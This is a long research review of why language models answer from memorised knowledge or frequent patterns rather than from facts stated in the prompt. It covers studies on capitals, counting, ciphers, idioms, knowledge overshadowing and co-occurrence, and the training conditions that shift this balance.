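Some of the other 14 models are not counterexamples, because they gave the remembered answer too rarely or too often to show a steady rise with frequency clearly. Qwen3-14B gave it at most 2.4% of the time in any group. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B gave it 62.6% of the time in the rarest group and 90.6% in the next, then mostly stayed around 90% or higher. The clearest exception is Qwen3-Base-14B, the version of Qwen3-14B before its final stages of training. Frequency made no difference to how often it gave remembered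 answers, even though its rate of 21% to 32% in every group could easily have risen or fallen.

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the Qwen3 exceptions. The first is that models trained on far more data store knowledge of even rarely mentioned countries firmly, so a country's frequency no longer predicts how firmly that knowledge is stored. Qwen3's developers report training it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The second is that the frequency estimates may not match the text Qwen3 learned from.

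The smaller Qwen3 models make the second explanation less likely. They reportedly had the same amount of training data, presumably from much the same sources, yet the same estimates predicted their answers well, with a correlation of 0.68 in Qwen3-Base-4B. For the same reason, the amount of data can't be the full explanation either. It would have to combine with model size, so that only the larger models had enough capacity to store facts about every country reliably. This would fit the popularity effect in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 models, since that test included films and people far more obscure than any country. Frequency may still matter in large models, but only for subjects rare enough that the models' knowledge of them is patchy.

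All of these frequency results come from one wording of the question, and the wording can matter more than the country. In the standard question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B gave the remembered capital in 0.0% of a sample of 2,000 prompts. It did so in 95.0% when an unfinished sentence starting "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. Both models had therefore memorized the capitals, even though they rarely or never gave them in the standard form. With the plain unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer 71.0% of the time, which would be far enough from both 0% and 100% to test for a frequency effect again.

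"Of course" may work by suggesting that the answer is common knowledge, though Fouilhé and colleagues don't establish why any particular phrase has its effect. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) also found that wording matters. The original study's prompts repeated part of the false statement, which made copying artificially strong.

Later training also changes how often a model answers from its stored facts rather than from the prompt, even when it starts with the same stored facts. On average, the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 gave the remembered capital 41.4 percentage points more often than the base models did, and the Reasoning versions gave it 13.8 points less often.

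### When the prompt also contains the remembered answer

Real documents often mention both the stated value and the remembered one. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, collected questions that models had answered wrongly from memory, then gave the models a real document containing the right answer. On average across six sets of questions, Llama2-7B kept its old answer only 1.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 3.5%.

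In many of the remaining cases, the old answer also appeared somewhere in the document. One model had answered "Beyoncé" when asked who was the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, and it kept that answer even though the document said that Coldplay had headlined with Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama2-7B, the old answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents where the model kept it, depending on the question set, but in only 5% to 28% of all the documents. But a document that names two plausible performers is also harder to read, so this comparison doesn't establish that memory caused the errors.

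Kortukov and colleagues therefore added the old answer to the prompt. When asked which station besides BBC Radio 5 would broadcast a game, the model had answered talkSPORT from memory, while the document named 5 Live Sports Extra. They inserted the line "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" after the document. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, such insertions raised Llama2-7B's share of old answers from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered its share of correct answers from 90.3% to 77.3%. The share of old answers rose for every model on every set of questions, by an average of 7.9 percentage points for Llama2-7B and 4.8 for the much larger Llama2-70B.

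This is expected if copying and recall add up, because the old answer now gets support from both. But the experiment doesn't control for the possibility that a model would copy *any* plausible station name from a line right above the question, whether or not it remembered that name. Comparing "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" with the same line naming a station that the model had not given from memory would show how much of the rise is due to memory.

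The extra line also seems to cause other errors in GPT-3.5. On one set of questions, the model's share of correct answers fell by 8.9 points while its share of old answers rose by only 1.6, so most of the new errors were other wrong answers. Removing the old answer from documents that already contained it made the models give that answer slightly less often, but they mostly replaced it with other wrong answers.

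Some test prompts contain the remembered answer by accident. One of the prompts that Yu and colleagues took from another dataset states that Google developed the Apple A5 chip. A model that answers "Apple" may be recalling a fact or may just be copying the first word of the chip's name. This is less of a problem with Poland and Warsaw, but it affects countries such as Mexico, whose capital is Mexico City.

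The "Unrelated text" line is artificial, but it imitates a common situation. A web page about a new office-holder often names the previous one, who may be the model's remembered answer. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's own answer on 23% to 34% of the web pages that contained the correct one. Depending on the model, 44% to 62% of those answers were wrong.

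### Familiar words and model judges

Companies use language models as judges to decide whether requests to other models are safe, and the judge's prompt often explains unfamiliar terms or sets out a policy. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested how much 13 such judges used this information. Some requests contained regional expressions in French, Arabic, Japanese or Korean, and others contained English slang or references to events from after July 2024. Each judge received the requests with and without an explanation of the unfamiliar term.

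Explanations changed the verdicts less often when a request's words were common in training text. Alloula and colleagues measured how common the words were by looking up each request's rarest meaningful word in FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. They used FineWeb for all 13 judges because they don't know what text each judge was trained on.

The pattern resembles the one for countries, but a judge can keep its verdict without overriding the explanation. If it can already interpret a common expression, the explanation adds no information. Common words with new meanings would be better evidence, but the results for these were mixed. Judges often changed their verdict on a request that used the name "LeBron" as recent slang. None did so for "learn Chinese", a taunt aimed at underperforming athletes, but that request seems harmless under either meaning.

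Alloula and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the safety policy. They told the judges, for example, that any mention of sex was unsafe and any mention of self-harm was safe. Following the changed policies meant reversing more than 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests, but the judges reversed only about 5%. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified more than 95% of texts about sports and other harmless topics correctly, so they didn't have a general problem following instructions. The definition of "unsafe" they had learned overrode the stated one, much as knowledge about a person or country overrides a stated fact.

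The word "unsafe" seems to act as a cue, as a player's name does. Alloula and colleagues kept the changed policies but asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". On the multilingual requests, the judges then adjusted their verdicts more than twice as much. Accuracy usually improved too, but when the judges assessed multilingual requests together with the replies to them under the strictest policy, the new labels lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) from 68.4% to 49.4%.

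## How do common words and values override a stated fact?

Frequency bias can affect an answer even when the question isn't about a subject the model could remember facts about. An older model asked to count a row of 23 letters may answer 20, a more common number. Current models make this kind of error mainly when the answer is hard to extract from the prompt, such as when they must count hundreds of identical letters or interpret a familiar idiom used literally.

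### Weighing the prompt against a prior

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, explain these errors with Bayes' rule, which here says:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well an answer fits the prompt. The second, the prior, is how probable the answer is without the prompt, and it causes frequency bias.

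Suppose a prompt contains 23 letters, and the model's reading of them favours "23" over "20" by 3 to 1. Its prior favours "20" by 10 to 1, because round numbers are more common in text. The combined odds are 10 to 3 in favour of "20", so a model that chooses between the two in proportion to their probabilities answers "20" about 77% of the time (10/13). In log-odds, the prompt contributes *s* = 1.10 towards "23" and the prior contributes *f* = 2.30 towards "20". The calculation is the same as in the footballer example. If the model read the letters more precisely and favoured "23" by 100 to 1, it would answer "23" about 91% of the time with the same prior.

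A row of 23 letters rules out "20" completely, so in principle the prior shouldn't matter here. McCoy and colleagues argue that models judge imperfectly how well an answer fits the input and leave some probability on wrong answers, so the prior can still affect which answer they give. Models should therefore do worse when the correct answer is unusual, even on tasks with a fixed procedure. This happened with GPT-4, which decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did better but still ranged from 92% down to 47%. In tests of logical inference, models show a related bias towards more frequent wording.

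The account describes what models do, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model computes a prior and a likelihood internally. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) don't claim this either in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They write a model's log-odds as a fixed prior plus the evidence in each prompt, and measure the prior by removing the evidence. They gave three small models random strings of letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted each letter along the alphabet. No shift fits a random string better than another, yet every model favoured some shifts over others. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of three. Because none of the prompts contained useful evidence, the study didn't test whether the log-odds equal the sum of the prior and the evidence.

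On its own, the account also can't explain why famous cities were harder to insert than obscure ones in the experiment on capitals.

### Counting, ciphers and acronyms

Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, looked for the prior inside Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They had the model count a row of identical letters, decode a word whose letters had all been shifted along the alphabet, and join the first letters of several words. The prompt determines the answer in each of these tasks, and none involves an entity the model could remember a competing fact about.

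Llama 3 still tended to answer with multiples of ten and common words. Given the coded word "jogjefm", it correctly decoded the letters one by one as i, n, f, i, d, e, l, but then wrote "infield" instead of "infidel". When counting, it never gave most of the numbers from 1 to 100, though the rows covered that range evenly. It was usually right when the true count was a multiple of ten and almost always wrong otherwise.

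Zhang and colleagues take the correct answers as a sign that Llama 3 can count some rows, but a model that outputs "40" for any count near 40 will also be right at 40. *CountVideoBench* (2026) tested video models on counting objects and found that their accuracy peaked at the numbers they gave most often, so the peaks were not evidence of better counting.

Zhang and colleagues then tried several ways of weakening the prior:

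| Version of Llama 3 8B | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuned, best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Steered towards the prompt | 9.5% | not reported | 3.9% |
| Word-frequency direction removed | 19.8% | not reported | 6.7% |

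Llama 3's accuracy at counting more than quadrupled when the prompt included "do not rely on your prior knowledge", even though this instruction gives no information about the answer. Avoiding round numbers alone could not explain the gain, because the model still had to pick the right number out of dozens. Llama 3 must have had better information about the count than its answers without the instruction reflected. The instruction made little difference to accuracy on the ciphers.

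Fine-tuning worked on all three tasks. No test answer had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so a model tested on 43 letters had never seen "43" as a correct answer during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already held the information it needed. The model couldn't have memorised the test answers, but it could have learned a new procedure. For example, moving each letter back one place works for any word, and Llama 3 could have learned to do it reliably from a few thousand examples repeated 50 times.

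Two control tasks help answer this objection: multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a letter a given number of times. The correct answers to both are rare strings, so the model should have no strong prior toward a different, common answer. Fine-tuning improved these tasks much less, as expected if its main effect elsewhere was to weaken the prior, but multiplication may also just be harder to learn from a small dataset. The counting errors are better evidence because their pattern changed. After fine-tuning, the peaks at multiples of ten disappeared and accuracy declined as the rows got longer.

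To see where the prior enters, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to guess a decoded word before it had seen the code. They compared the ranking of possible answers from this guess with the ranking at each layer when the model worked on the real question. Most of the 32 layers matched the prior either on every question or on none. This suggests that only some layers carry the prior, though a match in rankings doesn't prove that a layer causes the error.

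Deleting a single direction from the model's representations did not remove the prior. In the table, "steered towards the prompt" means pushing the representations along a direction that other researchers had linked to the choice between prompt and memory. This steering lowered accuracy slightly. Removing a direction linked to overall word frequency helped a little with counting but hurt with acronyms.

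### Which answers do models prefer?

Other counting tests support the idea that a model can hold the right count and still give the wrong one. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models identical lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model answered incorrectly, a simple statistical readout of its internal state still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a readout trained on shuffled labels. (Zhang and colleagues' own readouts fell to 0% on answers absent from the training data, but theirs had to produce a word or number the readout had never seen.)

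The wrong answers themselves fit the Bayesian account less well. If they came from how often numbers appear in ordinary text, models trained on similar text should make similar mistakes. But Qwen models and the larger Gemma often replaced an odd count with a nearby even one, OLMo mostly gave a few mid-sized numbers, and Llama nearly always counted too low. Ait Hou and colleagues also checked how often numbers occur in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents, but those frequencies did not explain which numbers it gave most often.

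The evidence from video models is also mixed. *RepProbe* (2026) finds that their counts of repeated actions follow the frequency of number words, but the correlation of 0.41 accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. The prior also depends on the task, and instruction tuning can change it. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction-tuned models avoid multiples of ten when asked to pick a number freely, although Llama 3 favoured those numbers when counting. Models without instruction tuning don't avoid them.

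Current models can count much further than Llama 3 8B before they make mistakes. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in increasingly long rows. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 89. The median limit was 50 and the highest was 627. Beyond a model's limit, accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of row lengths, and many of the wrong answers were round numbers. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern because the prior should have almost no effect while the model's reading of the row is precise, but should dominate when the reading becomes imprecise.

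Some errors have another cause. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers, which suggests that it lost a hundred rather than favoured a particular number. Written reasoning didn't help overall. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, though the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with it on.

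### When a frequent condition hides a rarer one

The common answer can also depend on only part of the prompt. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo, an open model with public training data, for outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Fei-Fei Li but also two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, because the answer reflected "AI scientist" and not "female".

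They call this *knowledge overshadowing*. When a question has two conditions, the model answers about as it would if the prompt contained only the dominant one. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training data and none of female ones. The search must have been narrow, since the model had evidently read about Li. In Bayesian terms, the prior is the distribution of answers given "AI scientist", and "female" is evidence too weak to shift it.

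To control the frequencies, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements in which one condition outnumbered another. They divided the rate at which a model answered a question about the rare condition with the frequent condition's answer by the rate at which it recalled the frequent answer correctly. When Llama-2-7B gave dates for invented events, this relative rate rose from 45.7% at a 10:1 ratio to 70.5% at 100:1. On questions containing "not", it rose from 72.7% to 83.0%.

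In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the same group proposed a formula for the relative rate, *R*. Suppose the training text often continues "Happy New" with "Year" and occasionally continues "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". A model that writes "Happy Groundhog Year" has let the frequent pattern hide the rare word. Three quantities affect how likely this is:

- *P*, the number of examples of the frequent pattern divided by the number of examples of the rare one
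- *L*, the length of the shared text plus the distinguishing text, divided by the length of the distinguishing text alone
- *S*, the size of the model

The law for the first is *R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀), where α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each tenfold increase in *P* therefore adds the same amount to *R*. The formulas for *L* and *S* have the same form. The rate also rises when a single decisive word sits in a longer shared passage and, less intuitively, when the model is larger.

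Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models that they trained from scratch on random sequences of tokens, varying one quantity at a time. They then used it to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences about invented facts. The average relative error was 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. That is good for a simple formula, but the line can't keep rising indefinitely, because two models in the group's earlier experiment with random tokens had already reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1. The three separate formulas also can't be used to predict what happens when two of the quantities change together.

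The controlled tests mostly concern frequency bias, because the models had no earlier knowledge of the random tokens or invented events. But the tests don't directly show whether a model would contradict a stated fact, because the prompt gives only the condition and the model has to recall the answer from training. The model has also seen the rare example less often, so part of *R* may reflect a fact that it never learned well.

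The examples from larger models are more mixed. GPT-4o said that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box had a 0% chance of being alive, but after a longer description of the box, it said 50%. That looks like world-knowledge bias, since 50% is the answer associated with the famous thought experiment. The longer description also mentioned a radioactive substance, which made the experiment easier to recognise, so length may not have been the cause. Testing an unfamiliar puzzle of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of recognition. Frequency bias more likely explains why a Qwen model named Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning, because the question named no one and his name is a common answer to questions about the field. Overshadowing therefore covers both biases, but the law has been tested almost entirely on one of them.

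### When the prompt's constraint loses to a common association

Hu and colleagues, whose car-wash question appeared earlier, offered a more general theory in July 2026. In it, a prompt contains "keys", cues such as "50 metres" or "car wash". Each key brings up a "task", a learned way to continue, such as choosing how to travel based on distance. The prior for a key-task pair is the key's frequency multiplied by how often the task accompanies it. Their main theorem is that the model favours the wrong answer if the wrong pair is sufficiently more frequent than the right one.

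The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that only two candidates matter and that nothing in the prompt changes their relative plausibility. In the counting example, this would be like answering without looking at the letters. Hu and colleagues also give a less restrictive version, in which the prompt can shift the odds up to some limit and the wrong answer wins if its prior advantage exceeds that limit. This version is much more realistic and close to the ordinary Bayesian account.

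*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured such a shift by varying the distance to the car wash and comparing the answers with those for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car lowered the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount at every distance, between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds depending on the model. At 100 metres this was too little to change the answer in six of the seven models, which switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. One would expect a constant shift if models add the prompt's evidence to the prior, as Cheng and colleagues had assumed but not tested.

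On 500 everyday questions of this kind, Hu and colleagues found error rates of 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. One of the questions is whether to tow a trailer to an inspector who needs to test its brakes or walk over without it.

In the questions about pairs of scientists, models made far fewer errors when the prompt included the relevant facts. When the prompt gave only a description and the two names, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model settings. Adding both scientists' profiles reduced the highest rate to 3.38% and left six of the eight settings with no errors. Without the profiles, missing knowledge explained only some of the errors. With low thinking effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 19% of the cases where it had correctly answered separate questions about both relevant facts.

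### Getting cold feet

A model may also find a statement in the prompt and still not act on it. *MWE-ECL* (He, Villavicencio and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with idioms, which have a common figurative reading and a rarer literal one. In one example, the prompt begins by describing either a warehouse that stores dried beans or a team that guards confidential plans. Up to about 128,000 tokens of irrelevant text follow, and then a sentence says that Riley "spilled the beans". The model has to choose whether Riley spilled actual beans or revealed a secret.

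Each case came with two matched checks. One asked the model to identify the opening scene, and the other removed the scene and asked what the idiom meant, to find the model's default reading. When the default was wrong, the eight models identified the scene in 98.9% to 100% of cases but chose the reading that fitted it in only 80.6% to 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest figure, keeping its default in about one case in five. When the default was right, the scene almost never changed it.

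The models misread "cold feet" most often. All 19 times, they took it to mean losing one's nerve, even though they had correctly identified the literal scene when asked about it in a separate request. A model might have recognized the scene in one request and missed it in the other, so He and colleagues put both questions in the same prompt for three of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro still identified every scene but misread 8% to 10% of the idioms, while GLM-5.1 made no errors. Distance was not the main cause of DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors, since it chose the right reading 89.1% of the time across all lengths and 88.0% at the longest.

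Idioms separate the two influences less cleanly than counting does, because the figurative meaning of "cold feet" is both the common reading and something the model has learned about that phrase. Three of the eight models, Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1, made no errors in the English test. He and colleagues had switched off extended thinking for the other five, so these three may have done better because they reasoned before answering rather than because they had a weaker prior.

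## Is knowledge of the world anything more than frequency in the training data?

A model learns that Messi is left-footed from repetition in its training data, which is also how it learns that most footballers are right-footed. One could therefore object that world-knowledge bias is just frequency bias applied to a narrower topic, because "left" is the common value in text about Messi, just as "right" is in text about footballers.

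Both biases come from patterns in the training text, as the objection says. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, so whatever it knows about Messi must come from those patterns. But the two biases depend on different frequencies, and researchers have changed one frequency while holding another fixed. Frequency also doesn't determine whether a model overrides its prompt, because when two models remember the same facts equally well, one can follow the prompt while the other follows its memory.

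### Three frequencies

The three counts from the test with countries and capitals also apply to Messi's preferred foot. Subject frequency is how often Messi is mentioned, value frequency is how often "left" appears (either anywhere or as the answer to this kind of question), and co-occurrence is how often the two appear together.

Frequency bias depends on how often a value appears in the training data, while world-knowledge bias depends mainly on how often the value appears together with the subject. How often the subject appears overall matters less directly. A famous goalkeeper may appear in thousands of articles that never mention his preferred foot, while the few articles about an obscure winger may all mention which foot he prefers.

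Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and values appear in OLMo's training data, separately and together. For each of 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays, they tested whether one simple linear formula could turn the model's representation of a subject into the answer. If so, they could edit the representation of Miles Davis to make the model answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". The success of these edits correlated most strongly with co-occurrence (0.82), followed by subject frequency (0.66) and value frequency (0.59).

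Co-occurrence was therefore the best predictor, though the three counts overlap, as they did in the unexplained result about famous cities. A model can also know a fact without having seen its terms together many times. OLMo named the right constellation for 84% of stars after seeing a few examples in the prompt, although a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, compared the effects of two of these frequencies on BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words: how often a value appears with a particular wording, such as "debuted on", whatever the subject, and how often it appears with the subject, whatever the question. On a scale where 100 means that a model always follows the count, the effect in the smaller BERT was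 12.4 for the wording and 18.5 for the subject. In RoBERTa, a similar model that they trained on the same text, the wording had the larger effect, at 16.6 compared with 5.8 for the subject.

The attribute made an even bigger difference. Across 25 versions of BERT, when the models were asked which country a city is the capital of, the effect of the subject was 57.6 and the effect of the wording was only 0.4. For genres of music, the effect of the wording was about 50. This supports the earlier point that capitals are a better test of world knowledge than attributes with one dominant value. Elazar and colleagues adjusted for other differences statistically instead of retraining the models on altered text, so a factor they overlooked could have distorted the estimates.

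### Splitting the log-odds

A little algebra separates what a model's answer about Messi owes to footballers in general from what it owes to Messi. Suppose the prompt contains no relevant fact. Let P(left) be the base rate of "left" among footballers and P(left | Messi) the probability that the model gives it for Messi. Then:

log [P(left | Messi) / P(right | Messi)] = log [P(left) / P(right)] + log [P(left | Messi) / P(left)] − log [P(right | Messi) / P(right)]

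The base rates on the right-hand side cancel, so the equation always holds. The first term on that side is the same for every footballer, and the other two together measure how far Messi's name shifts the odds from the base rate.

Suppose the base rate of "left" is 0.20 and the model gives "left" a probability of 0.95 for Messi. The total is log (0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94. The shared part is log (0.20 / 0.80), or −1.39, which favours "right". The specific part is the difference, 4.33, so Messi's name multiplies the odds of "left" by 76.

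The same calculation for the other two footballers, with rounded figures, gives:

| Player | Probability of "left" | Total log-odds | Shared part | Specific part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented player | 0.20 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Lionel Messi | 0.95 | 2.94 | −1.39 | 4.33 |
| A known right-footed player | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.39 | −1.56 |

The model's confidence is 95% for both known players, but the specific part is almost three times as large for Messi as for the right-footed player, for whom the shared part makes up nearly half of the total. A model's confidence in an answer is therefore a poor measure of its knowledge of the entity.

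The equation is true by arithmetic, so it would hold even if no part of the model represented a base rate. The split also depends on the reference class. If we compare Messi with people in general and assume that 10% are left-footed, the shared part is −2.20 and the specific part is 5.14. If we compare him with a group of players of whom half are left-footed, the shared part is zero and the specific part is 2.94. The model's answer is the same in both cases because we have changed only our definition of "common".

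Even an invented name can suggest a reference class. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that was trained on no text about Enrico Fermi but predicts that he was born in Rome because his name sounds Italian.

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained on biographies of invented people learned how common each value was before they learned which value belonged to whom. In between, their performance stayed flat at the "no knowledge baseline", the best possible score for a model that knows the overall distribution of values but nothing about individuals. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

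During the flat phase, the models' attention also shifted, from mostly the words that indicated the attribute towards the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat phase disappeared. These models therefore learned what was common across people first, and needed new attention patterns to learn facts about each person.

As soon as the models learned facts about people in their training data, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. A model's answer about a single invented player may therefore be far from the base rate, so averaging over many invented names gives a safer estimate of the part of the answer that is shared across names.

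### When a word merely goes with the name

The specific part can include associations that aren't facts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, describe a *co-occurrence bias*, in which a model prefers a word that often appears with the subject to the correct answer. They counted co-occurrences in the Pile, on which GPT-J was trained, and compared them with its errors:

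| Question | Correct answer (documents shared with subject) | GPT-J's answer (documents shared with subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Tim Mitchell born? | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Where did Yutaka Abe die? | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |
| Who owns Bell Labs? | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |

This case falls between the two biases. The model's answer, "London", may depend on the name Tim Mitchell, so the model might not give the same answer for just anyone. But the training data may never have mentioned a Tim Mitchell born in London, so the answer isn't necessarily a memorized fact.

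Kang and Choi also provide the best evidence for the objection. They built a "model" that answers each question only by counting, picking the candidate that appears in the most documents with the subject. When the candidates were all of the right type, it answered about 60% of the questions correctly, about as many as GPT-J. Much of what looks like knowledge in such a test could therefore be co-occurrence.

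In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct one did. The figure rose from 0% where the correct answer appeared in practically every document about the subject to 95% where it appeared in almost none. Some of this rise is automatic, because no word can appear more often than a correct answer that is in every document, and almost any plausible wrong answer appears more often than a correct answer that is in hardly any.

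Value frequency may also explain some of the errors. London, Tokyo and Google are common words, so they appear in documents with many different subjects. Pointwise mutual information would be a fairer measure, because it compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance. Kang and Choi tried it for predicting correct answers, but they used plain co-occurrence to classify the errors.

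*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that errors from associations are mostly about popular subjects. In Llama 3 8B, these errors made up only 1% of cases in the least popular of three groups. Kang and Choi's finding that the bias is worst for rare facts seems to conflict with this, but they measured the rarity of a pairing, not of a subject. Bell Labs is famous, so the model has many associations with it that can compete with Nokia.

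A model can also learn a fact from text that weakens the co-occurrence of the fact's terms. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts, for example that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lions. They trained some models on direct statements and others on passages that gave several cities a colour each and then gave only the colour of Andoria's capital. Within such a passage, Copperton appears with Andoria no more often than the other cities do.

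Both versions of Llama 3 8B answered every simple question correctly. On questions that took two steps, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, the version trained on direct statements scored 38.8% and the other scored 92.5%. The direct version also gave "Copperton" nearly the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is", as we would expect if it had mainly learned which words go together.

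Some co-occurrence remains in the indirect passages. If the other cities vary from passage to passage, Copperton still appears with Andoria more often than any other city does across the whole set. The passages also give the model practice at linking sentences, which two-step questions require. The experiment suggests that factual knowledge is more than co-occurrence, but that knowledge could still be entirely statistical, since a link through a colour is also a pattern in text.

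### The same facts, the opposite choice

The clearest evidence that frequency doesn't determine whether a model overrides its prompt comes from models trained on data that researchers wrote themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained small models on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each had a birth date, birth city, university and field of study. These values came from long lists with no dominant option like "right", so the experiment concerns world-knowledge bias.

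They changed one property of the text at a time and tested whether a model could answer questions about new people from a biography in the prompt. They also tested which value it gave when the prompt contradicted what it had learned about a familiar person.

| Training text | Answers about new people from the prompt | Choice in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One biography of each person per document | No | Remembered value |
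| Two biographies of each person per document | Yes | Stated value |
| Two, with 1% of values wrong in the document's first paragraph | 31.5% correct by the end | Remembered value |
| The same, with some people far more frequent than others | 84.0% correct by the end | Remembered value for frequent people, stated value for rare ones |

Repetition matters because the model can copy details from the first biography when predicting the second. If copying always works, the model learns to follow the prompt even when its own memory is strong. If a few values are wrong, it learns to rely on memory in some cases. But if everyone also appears equally often in the training data, the model gradually loses the ability to use the prompt at all, even for people who weren't in that data. Including people who appear rarely prevents this, because the model can't remember them well and still needs to copy.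 Only the combination of repetition, slight inconsistency and skewed frequency produced models that used both the prompt and memory well.

The second and third rows are the most relevant to the objection. With no context, the two models gave the correct value for familiar people nearly the same probability, 0.998 and 0.997. Their training data also mentioned each person equally often. Yet when the prompt contradicted the training data, one model usually gave the prompt's value and the other usually gave the remembered one. The same contrast appeared when some people were more frequent than others. For the most frequent people, the model trained on consistent text gave the remembered value in 19.5% of conflicts, and the model trained with 1% errors did so in 97.0%. In the footballer example's terms, the errors probably reduced *s*, the push of the prompt, and left *m*, the pull of memory,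 almost unchanged.

The errors were somewhat artificial because, unlike in real documents, they were always in the first paragraph and never in the later one. Remembering was therefore more accurate than copying whenever the two differed. Inconsistency within a document also differs from disagreement between sources, which Jeripity Venkata had tried to approximate with Wikidata edits.

Real models show some of the same behaviour. Pythia and OLMo followed the prompt early in training and shifted towards memory later. Instruction tuning then reversed the preference. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia gave the remembered capital in 86.8% of conflicts before instruction tuning and 18.3% after, while OLMo's share fell from 55.1% to 21.4%. Instruction tuning had the opposite effect in Ministral-3, so the result presumably depends on what the instruction data rewards.

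### Fine-tuning a model to ignore the name

Fine-tuning can also weaken the specific part while leaving the shared part in place. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) explain how in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, using a model with a single attention layer. To answer a question about Edwin Wallock's occupation, the model can draw on his name, which leads to whatever it remembers about him, or on the word "occupation", which leads to a generic answer such as "actor".

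Each fine-tuning step shifts attention towards either the person's name or the word "occupation", whichever would do more to correct the model's prediction. For Wallock, that is his name if the weights store facts about him strongly, and "occupation" if they store them only weakly. Because every question about an occupation contains that word, a shift towards it affects all of them, including questions about people whose facts are stored strongly. Those facts remain in the weights, but the model uses them less.

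Ghosal and colleagues then tested this on 7-billion-parameter models. They made two fine-tuning sets from questions about countries, sports and occupations, keeping only those whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One set was about popular subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel (popularity score 157,667), and the other was about obscure ones, such as Wallock (68). The test questions all had other answers, so a model that had learned to give a generic answer would get them wrong.

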